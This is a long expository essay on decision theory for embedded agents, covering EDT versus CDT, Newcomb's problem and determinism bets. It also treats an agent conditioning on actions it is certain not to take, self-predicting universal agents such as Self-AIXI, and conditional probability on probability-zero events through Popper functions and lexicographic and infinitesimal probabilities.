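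Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. If q is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes whatever q is.

Gibbard and Harper's formula works only if exactly one outcome would follow from each act. Lewis thought this condition fails for chancy events. If I don't toss a fair coin, it seems wrong to insist either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails. His formula uses counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be 0.5", and averages over those chances.

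### Which part of a machine is the action?

An intervention needs a single variable for the action. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a computer contains no such variable, because the action arises from the behaviour of many transistors and may be spread across several machines. Someone has to decide which part of this process counts as the action before the agent can cut the links between the action and its causes.

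A designer could leave out this detail and treat the action as one variable. Soares and Fallenstein agree that this may be a fine shortcut in practice, but they doubt that it always identifies the best action. Their example is a machine that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. Suppose the computation that leads to taking the $10 heats the machine enough to cause $6 of damage, while the one that leads to taking the $5 causes none. The computation causes both the action and the heat. Intervening on the action alone cuts its link to the computation, so the agent's estimate of the heat doesn't change. An agent that was going to take the $5 would then value taking the $10 at $10, although the damage would leave it with only $4.

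The designer could fix this by making the computation a variable and intervening on that instead. The agent would then value the $10 at 4 and take the $5. Soares and Fallenstein think it plausible that causal graphs can handle such problems, but say it is not yet obvious how. The rules for interventions don't determine where to intervene. To choose the computation, the designer had to know that the heat came from it and not from the action. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the choice of where to intervene determines whether the agent's copy changes along with the agent.

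### Determinism

In a deterministic world, the state at one time and the laws together determine everything that happens later. If you do not raise your arm in such a world, the past and the laws together made it impossible for you to raise it. Any world where you do raise it must have a different past or different laws. Lewis chose worlds with a nearly identical past and a small violation of the actual laws shortly before the action. He called this violation a small miracle.

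Arif Ahmed designed bets that make this choice costly. In one, as Kment presents it, you are certain that determinism is true, and you either raise your arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, makes it necessary that you keep your arm down.

| | Past and laws require the arm to stay down | Past and laws do not require this |
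|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, the past and the laws cannot have required it to stay down, so you are certain to lose $1. If you keep it down, they did require it, so you are certain to win $1. But you cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability p for the first column for both acts. Raising your arm has the value 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1. Keeping it down has the value p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, which is always lower, so CDT recommends raising your arm.

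Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, prefer to hold the laws fixed and let the whole past differ slightly. On this theory of counterfactuals, CDT gives the right answer for Ahmed's bet. Kment replies with a bet that has the same payoffs but is about whether the laws, whatever they are, together with the actual world's state yesterday, require your arm to stay down. The nearest worlds have the same laws as ours, and the proposition you bet on is about the actual past, so supposing a different act does not change whether it is true. CDT again recommends raising your arm.

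Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a general proof, which Fusco restates. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that you firmly believe, and let H be the full description of the initial conditions that, under D, lead you to raise your hand. You face two problems:

- In the first, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if D is false.
- In the second, you get a large sum m if H is true, whatever you do, and you get a small extra sum t if you do not raise your hand.

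Elga thinks you should raise your hand in the first problem because you are confident of D. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem, so a causal decision theorist should leave their hand down and collect t. Elga proves that no single set of probabilities supports both choices. P₁ denotes your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P₂ denotes them on the supposition that you don't.

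1. Raising your hand is better in the first problem only if P₁(D) > P₂(not-D).
2. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as well. So P₁(H) is at least P₁(D).
3. If you do not raise your hand and H is true, D must be false. So P₂(not-D) is at least P₂(H).
4. It follows that P₁(H) > P₂(H). Raising your hand in the second problem then has an advantage of m × (P₁(H) − P₂(H)), which is greater than t if t is small enough.

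The proof does not depend on how the agent makes its suppositions, so a new theory of nearest worlds would not block it. Fusco questions the proof's assumption that the agent starts both problems with the same probabilities. She relies on "decision dependence", the idea that an option's value can change as the agent becomes more confident about what it will do.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple example. A demon has predicted whether you will take a red, a green or a transparent box. The transparent box always contains £100, but the contents of the other two depend on her prediction. If she predicted red, the red box contains £120 and the green box £130. If she predicted green, the red box contains £90 and the green box £70. If she predicted transparent, both contain £100. If you think the three predictions are equally likely, the red box has the highest expected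 value, at about £103. But once you lean towards the red box, you should become more confident that she predicted red, and the green box starts to look better.

Fusco argues that a version of CDT developed by Brian Skyrms, which tracks these changes during deliberation, can use different probabilities for Elga's two problems. The inequalities in the proof then concern different probabilities, so they no longer contradict each other. In this version, CDT's recommendation depends on how the agent's beliefs about its own choice develop, so someone building an agent has to specify this as well.

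Kment instead revises CDT. He evaluates an act only at possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact your decision does not affect, and he assumes that the act is compatible with those facts. So you should follow EDT to the extent that you think such facts determine your action, and CDT to the extent that you think they don't. This gives the right answer to Ahmed's bets. It is less helpful to a program that knows its own code determines its action, because the program should then follow EDT entirely. If it is also certain that it will take the $10, the value EDT assigns to taking the $5 is undefined.

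### Fusco's collapse lemma

Counterfactuals seemed to avoid this problem because P(a > o) can be defined even when the act a has probability zero. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco discusses a result that removes this advantage for agents that consider what they will learn by acting.

Andy Egan proposed that an agent considering an act a should use the probability she would give the counterfactual "if I did a, o would result" after learning that she had chosen a, written P(a > o|a). In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people want to kill and also makes them shoot badly. Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, so she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and would hit the dictator if she fired. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore recommends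 shooting. But deciding to shoot would give her evidence that she has the lesion and would miss. Egan thinks she should take this evidence into account by using P(a > o|a), and that she should not shoot.

Gibbard and Harper had already shown what happens to this probability. If a is true, the nearest world where a is true is the actual world. In that case, a > o is true just when o is true, so

P(a > o|a) = P((a > o) and a) / P(a) = P(o and a) / P(a) = P(o|a).

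Egan's proposal therefore makes the same recommendations as EDT. In Newcomb's problem, given that you take only the opaque box, your probability that you would get the million if you took only that box is 0.99. Using this probability and the corresponding one for taking both boxes, the causal formula recommends taking one box. Fusco shows that Lewis's version, which uses counterfactuals about chances, also reduces to EDT.

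Fusco describes two replies. The first is that Egan's argument only restates the appeal to evidence that causal decision theorists already reject in Newcomb's problem, so it is not a separate reason to revise causal decision theory. The second, which she prefers, is that people do not update on counterfactuals about chance by ordinary conditioning. She compares these counterfactuals to sentences with "might". Someone who accepts that it might rain should give rain a probability above zero, but conditioning can't raise a probability from zero.

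The lemma does not affect Gibbard and Harper's original formula, because that formula uses P(a > o), not P(a > o|a). The lemma also applies only if P(a) is positive, since its proof divides by P(a). An agent that is certain it will take the $10 can still give "if I took the $5, I would get $5" a probability of 1. If its designer has told it to condition on each act before evaluating the act, as Egan suggests, the agent can no longer use that probability and has to divide by zero.

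### Impossible antecedents

Under Lewis's definition, a counterfactual is "vacuously" true, whatever its consequent, when there is no accessible world where its antecedent is true. The standard theories therefore count "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" as true, since squaring the circle is mathematically impossible. Timothy Williamson defends this verdict. He thinks such sentences seem false only because people judge them by a rule of thumb that is usually reliable but fails here. Other philosophers add impossible worlds to the theory so that some of these counterfactuals can be false.

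The standard verdict that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true has practical consequences for a program that reasons about its own output. If A() is a deterministic program that returns 10, there is no possible world where it returns 5. "If A() returned 5, U() would return 5" is therefore true, but so is the same sentence with 0 or a million in place of the second 5. Gibbard and Harper's formula requires exactly one outcome for each act, so strictly it assigns no value to taking the $5. If a programmer ignored this requirement and gave all of these counterfactuals a probability of 1, taking the $5 could score higher than taking the $10, as it did under Adams's convention for indicatives.

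Under the standard semantics, counterfactuals about a program's output have the same truth values as material conditionals. If the antecedent is impossible, both are true. If the antecedent states what the program actually returns, both are true exactly when the consequent is true. Evaluating a counterfactual at the nearest worlds has an advantage over the material conditional only when the antecedent is false but possible.

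A designer could avoid the impossible antecedent by asking about the machine instead of the program. A machine running A() could hand over the wrong bill, for example because of a chip fault, even though A() itself cannot return 5. This is enough for a choice between two bills on a table. It is not enough in the twin prisoner's dilemma if the agent is supposed to take account of its copy, because a fault in one machine does not change what the other does. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want the agent to suppose a different output for the algorithm itself, so that every machine running it changes together. But it is logically impossible for the algorithm to return anything except its actual output, so under the standard semantics every counterfactual that supposes a different output is true.

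## What happens when an agent conditions on an action it is certain not to take?

EDT scores each action by its expected utility conditional on taking it:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o), where P(o|a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5. The formula works for that bill: the agent takes it with probability 1, is sure to get $5, and scores it at 5. To score the other bill, the agent needs the probability that it gets $10 given that it takes the $10. Its probability of taking the $10 is 0. The probability that it takes the $10 and also gets $10 can't be higher than that, so it is 0 as well, and

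P(gets $10 | takes $10) = 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a divide-by-zero error. The quotient would have to be a number x such that x × 0 = 0, which is true of every number. The agent's probabilities are therefore equally consistent with a world where the $10 always pays $10 and one where it never does. The agent may have read the text of U() and know exactly what each bill pays, but that knowledge doesn't enter the ratio.

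An agent that is certain it will take the $10 gets the same error for the $5, but the missing score does no harm because the $10 is the better choice.

### Where the certainty comes from

An agent might read its own source code and become certain that it won't take a particular action. It can reach this certainty through a general argument about the code that is shorter than the computation, or by being logically omniscient. It can't do so by running a complete copy of itself, because the copy would start another copy and none of them would finish.

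An agent can also learn what it does by watching itself, and its learning method affects whether an action it hasn't taken gets probability zero. Suppose its self-model contains two hypotheses, "I always take the $5" and "I always take the $10", each with probability 1/2. If it takes the $5 even once, perhaps because of a chip fault, Bayes' rule eliminates the second hypothesis and the probability of taking the $10 drops to exactly zero. An agent that uses raw frequencies also assigns zero, because it has never taken the $10. Laplace's rule of succession never assigns zero, because it adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record. After a thousand choices of the $5, it gives the $10 a probability of 1/1002.

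### Filling in the missing score

A programmer who sees the error message will probably add a line of code to handle it, most simply by skipping any action whose score is undefined. The agent then compares only the actions it might take. If it is certain it will take one action, it has no others to compare and chooses that action, whether it is taking the good bill or the bad one.

Another option is to give every undefined action a fixed score v. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it switches to the $10 whenever v is more than 5. It is then better off, but its certain prediction was wrong. A cautious programmer might instead assign the worst possible payoff, here $0, and then the agent never switches. The table shows which bill the agent ends up taking.

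| Rule for the undefined action | Agent certain it will take the $5 | Agent certain it will take the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip it | $5 | $10 |
| Score it at 2 | $5 | $10 |
| Score it at 7 | $10 | $10 |
| Score it at 12 | $10 | $5 |
| Score it at 0, the worst payoff | $5 | $10 |

If the agent gives a score of 7 to any action it is certain not to take, it takes the $10 whatever it starts out believing, so the only certainty it can correctly hold is that it will take the $10. This works only because 7 lies between 5 and 10, and a programmer who knows that has already compared the bills. If the choice is between $50 and $100, an agent that is certain it will take the $50 scores the $100 at 7 and takes the $50. With a score of 12, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 always takes the bill it was certain it would not take, so no certainty about its own action can be correct.

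None of these rules uses any information about the $10. If someone replaced the bill with an empty envelope or a cheque for a million dollars, an agent certain of taking the $5 would give the replacement the same score and make the same choice. A useful score has to depend on what the agent is actually offered. Philosophers have proposed less arbitrary ways to define the missing conditional probabilities, including Popper functions, which take conditional probability as basic, and infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

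### Should an agent have probabilities for its own options?

Some philosophers would say that the agent's mistake was assigning probabilities to its own options in the first place. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One of their arguments is that betting odds, which many philosophers use to explain degrees of belief, don't measure an agent's beliefs about its own options. The agent would refuse a ticket that costs $4 and pays $8 if it takes the $5, because buying the ticket and taking the $5 would leave it with $9, less than the $10 it can have without the ticket. But it would accept a ticket at the same odds that costs $40 and pays $80, because it could then take the $5 and end up with $45. Its willingness to bet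 depends on how much it stands to gain, so the odds aren't evidence of what it expects to do.

They also argued that these probabilities would be useless, because an agent chooses by comparing what its options lead to, not how likely it is to choose them. Levi went further and held that an option is open to an agent only if the agent regards taking it as a serious possibility. If the agent is sure it will choose rationally and knows which option is best, it no longer regards the others as possible. That leaves only one option, so the agent has no use for a theory of rational choice.

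James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied separately in 2002, and Alan Hájek in 2016. Joyce objected that the betting argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. The bet changes the agent's reasons for acting, so it disturbs the belief it was supposed to measure, but this doesn't show that the agent has no such belief. Rabinowicz found that neither the betting argument nor the argument from uselessness rules out self-prediction. Hájek defended assigning probabilities to options during deliberation.

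A ban on an agent assigning probabilities to its own actions is also hard to limit to actions. In this example, "The $5 bill will still be on the table in a minute" is true exactly when the agent takes the $10. If the agent can't assign a probability to taking the $10, it can't assign one to the statement about the table either, although a bystander can, and the agent itself could have an hour earlier.

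Levi directed a related complaint at CDT. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the oracle is right 99% of the time, the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), where p is the probability that you will take one box. Anyone who puts the chance of the million at 1/2 must therefore also accept that p = 1/2. Joyce denied that CDT forces people to make such predictions. A causal decision theorist can leave both probabilities open here, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever they are.

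On Levi's view, a machine that has read its own code and proved that it will take the $5 no longer has a choice. The $10 is not one of its options, so it makes no mistake by leaving it. This agrees with the rule that skips undefined actions, but an owner who wanted $10 still gets $5. The practical lesson is to keep the machine from learning its action before it has chosen. That could be difficult, because the machine would also have to avoid learning what an exact copy of itself will do. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) also points out that a machine which has to check, repair or upgrade itself needs a reliable model of its own workings.

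Joyce would let the machine keep predicting its own actions. He thinks that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, and that they help to explain its action but not to justify it. This suits CDT, whose formula never divides by the probability of an act. EDT can't ignore these probabilities. They don't affect its scores as long as they are positive and P(o|a) stays the same, but an act with probability zero has no score. Self-fulfilling beliefs are also worrying when the machine predicts that it will take the $5, since that prediction can fulfil itself too.

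A designer can accept both that self-prediction is possible and often useful, and that assigning an action a probability of exactly zero should not determine the action's value.

### Planning over many steps

Everitt and colleagues (2015) show how formal models of such agents usually deal with the problem. They begin with what they call Savage decision theory, in which the agent is given a separate probability distribution over outcomes for each action. This model meets Spohn's demand because it doesn't require a probability for the action itself. An embedded agent has to work out those distributions, and EDT does so by conditioning on the action.

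In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent takes a series of actions and receives an observation after each one. A hidden state of the world can affect both what the agent observes and what it does. They require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability in every hidden state, after every history possible in that state. Otherwise, they write, the agent "could not deliberate" about taking the action. They also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the model is uncertain about actions that the policy already determines. They accept this mismatch partly because the environment contains the agent and might change the agent's algorithm, in which case the agent would not do what it had planned.

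The requirement rules out perfect predictors, so in their version of Newcomb's problem the predictor's error probability ε must be greater than zero. This is stricter than EDT needs for a single choice. If the two hidden states are equally likely and the predictor never errs, the agent still takes one box with probability 1/2 and both boxes with probability 1/2, so the probabilities conditional on each action are defined.

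In a decision problem with multiple steps, an evidential agent can condition on its next action or on its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent may meet a kitten later, and it can pay a doctor now to test for and remove the parasite. If the agent conditions on its policy, it treats its policy of not petting kittens as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. If it conditions only on its next action, it doesn't have that evidence yet, so it sees the doctor.

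A whole policy can have probability zero even when each of its actions is likely. If an agent's model assigns each planned action a probability of 0.9, it assigns ten in a row a probability of about 0.35 and an endless series a probability of zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore give the agent a finite lifetime. They also consider whether an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Their definition mostly prevents this because the agent may adopt only plans that it would carry out, and once it was raining, it would usually have a better action available.

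### Universal agents that predict themselves

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, treats its actions as inputs and gives them no probabilities. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, which adds a self-model. Self-AIXI looks one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own later behaviour instead of planning everything in advance. It keeps one weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment and a separate one about its own policy.

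Each environment hypothesis still takes the action as an input, so the immediate payoff of an action does not depend on how likely the agent is to take it. Such an agent can be certain that it will take the $5 and still assign the $10 a value of 10, if its environment hypotheses are right about the bills. But it may still have to divide by zero when it predicts what it would do after taking the $10. To make that prediction, it should update its self-model on having taken the $10, and Bayes' rule then divides by the probability of that action, which is zero.

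One formula in the 2023 paper avoids the division by leaving the self-model's weights as they were before the action. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues think this was probably unintended, and note that it would turn Self-AIXI into a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI if the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers and the agent is "sensible off-policy". The second condition means that, on average, the agent's shortfall from the best achievable value is at most slightly larger after the worst next action than after the action it takes. The ratio must be less than 1/γ, where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.11. The proof needs such a condition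 because the self-model learns from actions the agent took, which alone do not show how it would behave after other actions.

Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that meets the first assumption by using a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the device. A program might ask which bill it will take and then take the other one. In that case the oracle answers at random, so neither bill is certain. Wyeth and colleagues say nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of policies and environments, and they call the condition "slightly unnatural". *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) drops the condition and makes Self-AIXI occasionally take random actions, which is enough to prove that the agent ends up close to optimal.

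Other models use a single distribution for actions and observations together. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of AIXI, suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables and conditioning on them. Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, works this way. The conditional probabilities are defined only if every finite history has positive probability. Joint AIXI meets this requirement because its distribution mixes a large enough set of hypotheses.

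A positive probability does not guarantee a good forecast. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each observation repeats the agent's last action, much as U() returns whatever A() returns. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never converges to this rule. An adversary chooses these sequences, and it is unknown whether the agent would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes the failure in deterministic environments.

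Meulemans and colleagues also condition on actions, partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions. They call their positivity requirement a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can easily meet it by including one hypothesis on which everything, including its own actions, happens at random. They also prove that if the agent gives enough weight to the true world, with itself in it, its self-model converges to its actual policy. If the agent settles on one bill, the probability it assigns to taking the other therefore shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

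The random hypothesis makes the division possible, but the resulting value may not reflect the action's actual payoff. Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses. On one, it takes the $5 and gets $5. On the other, it picks a bill at random and gets $0, $5 or $10 with equal probability. Conditioning on taking the $10 eliminates the first hypothesis, so the agent values the $10 at 5, whatever the bill is really worth. This is the same as assigning the fixed score v, with v set to the average of the possible payoffs. To value the $10 correctly, the agent needs a hypothesis on which it takes the $10 and gets the bill's actual payoff.

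## Can conditional probability be defined on events of probability zero?

Suppose someone picks a point at random from the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. If the point lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere should be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero, and the ratio formula gives 0/0. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) credits this example to Émile Borel and uses it to argue that the ratio formula does not define conditional probability. People understood "the probability of B, given A" long before anyone wrote down the formula, and they can see the answer in cases like this one, where the formula is undefined.

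The same thing happens in finite cases. A person who learns that a die landed on an odd number gives "it landed on an even number" probability zero. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should still be 1, but the ratio is undefined.

Some philosophers reply that a rational person never gives probability zero to anything possible. Hájek points out that ordinary Bayesian updating breaks this rule, because it gives the evidence probability 1 and everything incompatible with it probability zero. Real-valued probabilities can't satisfy the rule for continuous quantities. At most two mutually exclusive outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive probability. A continuous quantity has uncountably many possible values.

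Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion. The ratio P(A ∩ B)/P(A) then constrains P(B|A) only when P(A) is positive, and P(B|A) can have a value in other cases, such as when P(A) is zero. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, describes the choice between this view and defining conditional probability by the ratio as still disputed.

Hájek's proposal would keep EDT from failing on an undefined probability. An agent could be certain that it will take the $5 and still have a value for P(gets $10 | takes $10), though it is less clear what that value should be. In Hájek's examples, the answer is obvious from logic (anything is certain given itself) or symmetry (half the equator is in the west), but neither determines how much the agent would get if it took the $10.

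### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms of 1933 made the ratio formula standard, knew about the problem and had another method for continuous quantities. It starts with an experiment, such as measuring the latitude of the random point. A function f then assigns a probability of B to each possible result x, and f has to produce the right totals. For every set S of results that has a probability,

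∫_S f(x) dP(x) = P(B and the result is in S).

If B is "the point is in the western hemisphere", f(x) = 1/2 works at every latitude, because half of any strip between two latitudes lies in the west. This gives the expected answer for the equator.

The answer depends on the experiment, however. Suppose the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles, and we want the probability that it is within 30° of the equator. We can measure longitude and consider thinner and thinner wedges between two meridians. A wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, and half of its area lies within 30° of the equator, so the answer is 1/2. We can also consider thinner and thinner bands of constant width around the circle. The part of the circle within 30° of the equator covers 120 of its 360 degrees, so the answer is then 1/3.

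This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The circle and the distribution of points are the same in both cases. Kolmogorov's method avoids a contradiction by defining the probability relative to an experiment, so there is no single probability given the circle alone. Hájek mentions a similar difficulty with the equator, where someone who approached it through strips that were fatter in the west would get a probability above 1/2 that the point is in the west.

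A choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill gives a simpler version of the paradox. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/n to taking the $10 and getting $10, 1/n² to taking the $10 and getting nothing, and the rest to taking the $5. As n grows, the probability of taking the $5 approaches 1, and P(gets $10 | takes $10) = n/(n + 1) also approaches 1. If the two small probabilities are swapped, the probability of taking the $5 still approaches 1, but P(gets $10 | takes $10) = 1/(n + 1) approaches 0.

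Kolmogorov's method doesn't help the agent choose between these limits. If the experiment is "see which bill the agent takes", taking the $10 has probability zero, so f can have any value there.

Pruss (2011) gives another reason to think that unconditional probabilities don't determine conditional probabilities on events of probability zero. He compares two random numbers that have the same unconditional probabilities, although one of them can never be exactly 1/2. Given that the result is either 1/2 or 3/4, the probability of 1/2 should be one half for the number that can equal 1/2 and zero for the one that can't.

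### Popper functions

Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti made conditional probability the basic notion in the 1930s. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, lists three axioms, which he credits essentially to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

1. P(A|A) = 1.
2. If A and B can't both be true, P(A or B|C) = P(A|C) + P(B|C).
3. If A implies B and B implies C, then P(A|C) = P(A|B) × P(B|C).

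A Popper function satisfies these axioms and two conditions on the events that an agent can condition on. If the agent can condition on A, it can condition on anything that A implies. If it can condition on C and P(B|C) is positive, it can condition on "B and C". The unconditional probability of A is its probability given something that is certain to be true. When P(B) is positive, the third axiom implies the ratio formula.

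Rényi's version is more permissive. It requires only that the events an agent can condition on be closed under "or", so an agent that can condition on A and on B can also condition on "A or B". Rényi showed that an ordered family of measures can represent any such system. Each measure's total need not be 1 and can even be infinite.

For an agent that is certain it will take the $5, the first axiom gives P(takes $10 | takes $10) = 1. The third axiom connects the agent's unconditional probabilities to the payoff:

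P(takes $10 and gets $10) = P(gets $10 | takes $10) × P(takes $10).

Both unconditional probabilities are zero, so the equation doesn't constrain the conditional probability. The conditional probability now has a value, but the axioms allow it to be any number from 0 to 1.

### A two-level system for the $5 and the $10

A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of ordinary probability functions, μ₀, μ₁ and so on. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed the theory of these systems in 1991. Halpern suggests thinking of μ₀ as an agent's main hypothesis and the later functions as its fallback hypotheses. The agent relies on μ₀ until it observes something that μ₀ gives probability zero, and then moves down the list.

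To condition on an event, the agent removes every function that gives the event probability zero and applies the ratio formula to each of the rest. The most important remaining function gives the ordinary conditional probability. The result is undefined only if every function on the list gives the event probability zero.

The table shows two such systems, L and M, for an agent that is certain it will take the $5. They have the same first level and different second levels.

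| What happens | μ₀ in both systems | μ₁ in system L | μ₁ in system M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 and gets $5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the $10 and gets $10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the $10 and gets $0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both systems, conditioning on taking the $5 leaves μ₀, so the $5 scores 5. Conditioning on taking the $10 removes μ₀ and leaves μ₁. In system L, the agent is then sure to get $10, so the $10 scores 10 and the agent takes it. In system M, the agent is sure to get nothing, so the $10 scores 0 and the agent takes the $5.

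The second level, μ₁, can also assign intermediate probabilities. If it gives probability q to getting $10 and 1 − q to getting nothing, taking the $10 scores 10q, and the agent takes it when q is above 1/2. By choosing q, a designer can therefore produce any score from 0 to 10 without changing what the agent expects to happen.

Both systems obey all the rules for lexicographic probabilities, so the designer can't use those rules to choose between them. Experience may not help either. An agent with system M takes the $5 and gets $5, as it expected, and never finds out that it was wrong about the $10. An agent with system L takes the $10, so its certainty that it would take the $5 turns out to be false. To give that agent a correct prediction without changing the scores of 10 and 5, the designer could have μ₀ assign probability 1 to the agent taking the $10 and getting $10, and μ₁ assign probability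 1 to it taking the $5 and getting $5.

Systems L and M differ in how firmly the agent believes the payoff rule, "the agent gets the value of the bill it takes". Halpern distinguishes a weak belief, which has probability 1 at the first level, from a certain belief, which has probability 1 at every level. The payoff rule is a certain belief in L but only a weak belief in M, where the agent gives it up when it supposes that it takes the $10.

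A designer who knows the text of U() can make the agent certain of the payoff rule, which gives the right answer for the two bills. But the designer has then used knowledge of the payoffs to choose the second level, so the answer did not come from the theory of conditional probability. In harder cases, the designer also has to decide which other beliefs to protect, such as whether an agent that supposes it takes the $10 should also suppose that a copy of its program does. Coherent second levels can differ on this.

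Game theorists find a similar freedom in beliefs about moves that had probability zero. In an example from *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026), a player who learns that two of four earlier players unexpectedly deviated can hold any belief about which two.

The second level has more influence here than it usually has in economics. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), which is about designing rules for groups of people with private information, uses the standard ranking, in which the designer compares expected payoffs at the first level and uses later levels only to break ties. For an agent that conditions on its own actions, the second level supplies the whole score of any action that the first level rules out. The second level can therefore determine whether the agent gets $5 or $10, even though the agent gives it no weight in its ordinary predictions.

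### Infinitesimal probabilities

An agent can also avoid dividing by zero by giving the unexpected action an infinitesimal probability ε. It can combine the two levels of a lexicographic system into one function, (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁, which assigns probability ε to taking the $10. In system L, P(gets $10 | takes $10) is then ε/ε = 1, and in system M it is 0/ε = 0. The ε cancels, so the scores are the same as before.

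These infinitesimals describe only what the agent believes, and an agent that really did explore with infinitesimal probability would be a different design.

Hájek rejects using infinitesimals to rescue the ratio formula. He objects that nobody can specify a particular infinitesimal, because many mathematical models contain them and there is no way to single out one model. He also says that countable additivity makes no sense for infinitesimals. Countable additivity is Kolmogorov's requirement that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs equals the sum of their probabilities.

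The objection about specifying an infinitesimal seems weak in the case of the two bills. Halpern uses a number system that adds a single symbol ε to the real numbers and builds its other numbers from these by arithmetic. He proves that when there are finitely many possible worlds, the choice of ε doesn't affect which option has the higher expected utility.

Halpern also defines countable additivity for infinitesimals, but the definition has an odd consequence. Suppose one outcome has probability 1/3 − ε, and an infinite list of other outcomes has a total probability of 1/3. An agent would then prefer a bet on the single outcome to a bet on the first n outcomes in the list, however large n is, but would prefer a bet on the whole list to a bet on the single outcome.

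### When are these frameworks equivalent?

Halpern's results depend on whether the number of possible worlds is finite and whether the lexicographic system is "structured". A system is structured if each function on its list gives probability 1 to some event that all the earlier functions give probability zero. Systems L and M are both structured.

| Comparison | Finitely many worlds | Infinitely many worlds |
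|---|---|---|
| Popper functions and structured lexicographic systems | They correspond one to one | They correspond one to one if both are countably additive; otherwise, some Popper functions match no structured system |
| Lexicographic systems in general and infinitesimal probabilities | They can represent exactly the same preferences | Every lexicographic system has an infinitesimal equivalent, but some infinitesimal probabilities have no lexicographic equivalent, even with countable additivity |
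| Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities | They correspond one to one only if infinitesimal differences in conditional probability are ignored | The same |

The finite results apply to the two bills. Since L and M are structured, each has a matching Popper function and a matching infinitesimal probability, and the reversal occurs in all three frameworks.

Popper functions can't make every distinction that the others can, even when there are only two possible worlds. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails at the first level, and is certain of heads at the second. It prefers a $1 bet on heads to a $1 bet on tails, but prefers a $1.01 bet on tails to either. No Popper function represents these preferences. The philosopher Vann McGee wrote that Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities "amount to the same thing", but Halpern disagrees because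 the correspondence between them doesn't preserve differences like this one.

When there are infinitely many worlds, Popper functions can describe some cases that structured lexicographic systems can't. In Robert Stalnaker's example, someone picks a natural number, and given that the number is in a particular finite set, each member of that set is equally likely. A structured lexicographic system would need an ordinary probability function that gave every natural number the same positive probability, and those probabilities would add up to more than 1. A probability function with infinitesimal values can describe the example by giving each number the probability ε. The example violates countable additivity, and Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that no such example exists when countable additivity holds.

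The correspondence between Popper functions and lexicographic systems also depends on which events the agent can condition on. Halpern gives an example with four worlds in which the agent conditions only on pairs:

- Given worlds 1 and 3, world 3 is twice as likely as world 1.
- Given worlds 2 and 4, world 2 is twice as likely as world 4.
- Given worlds 1 and 2, they are equally likely.
- Given worlds 3 and 4, they are equally likely.

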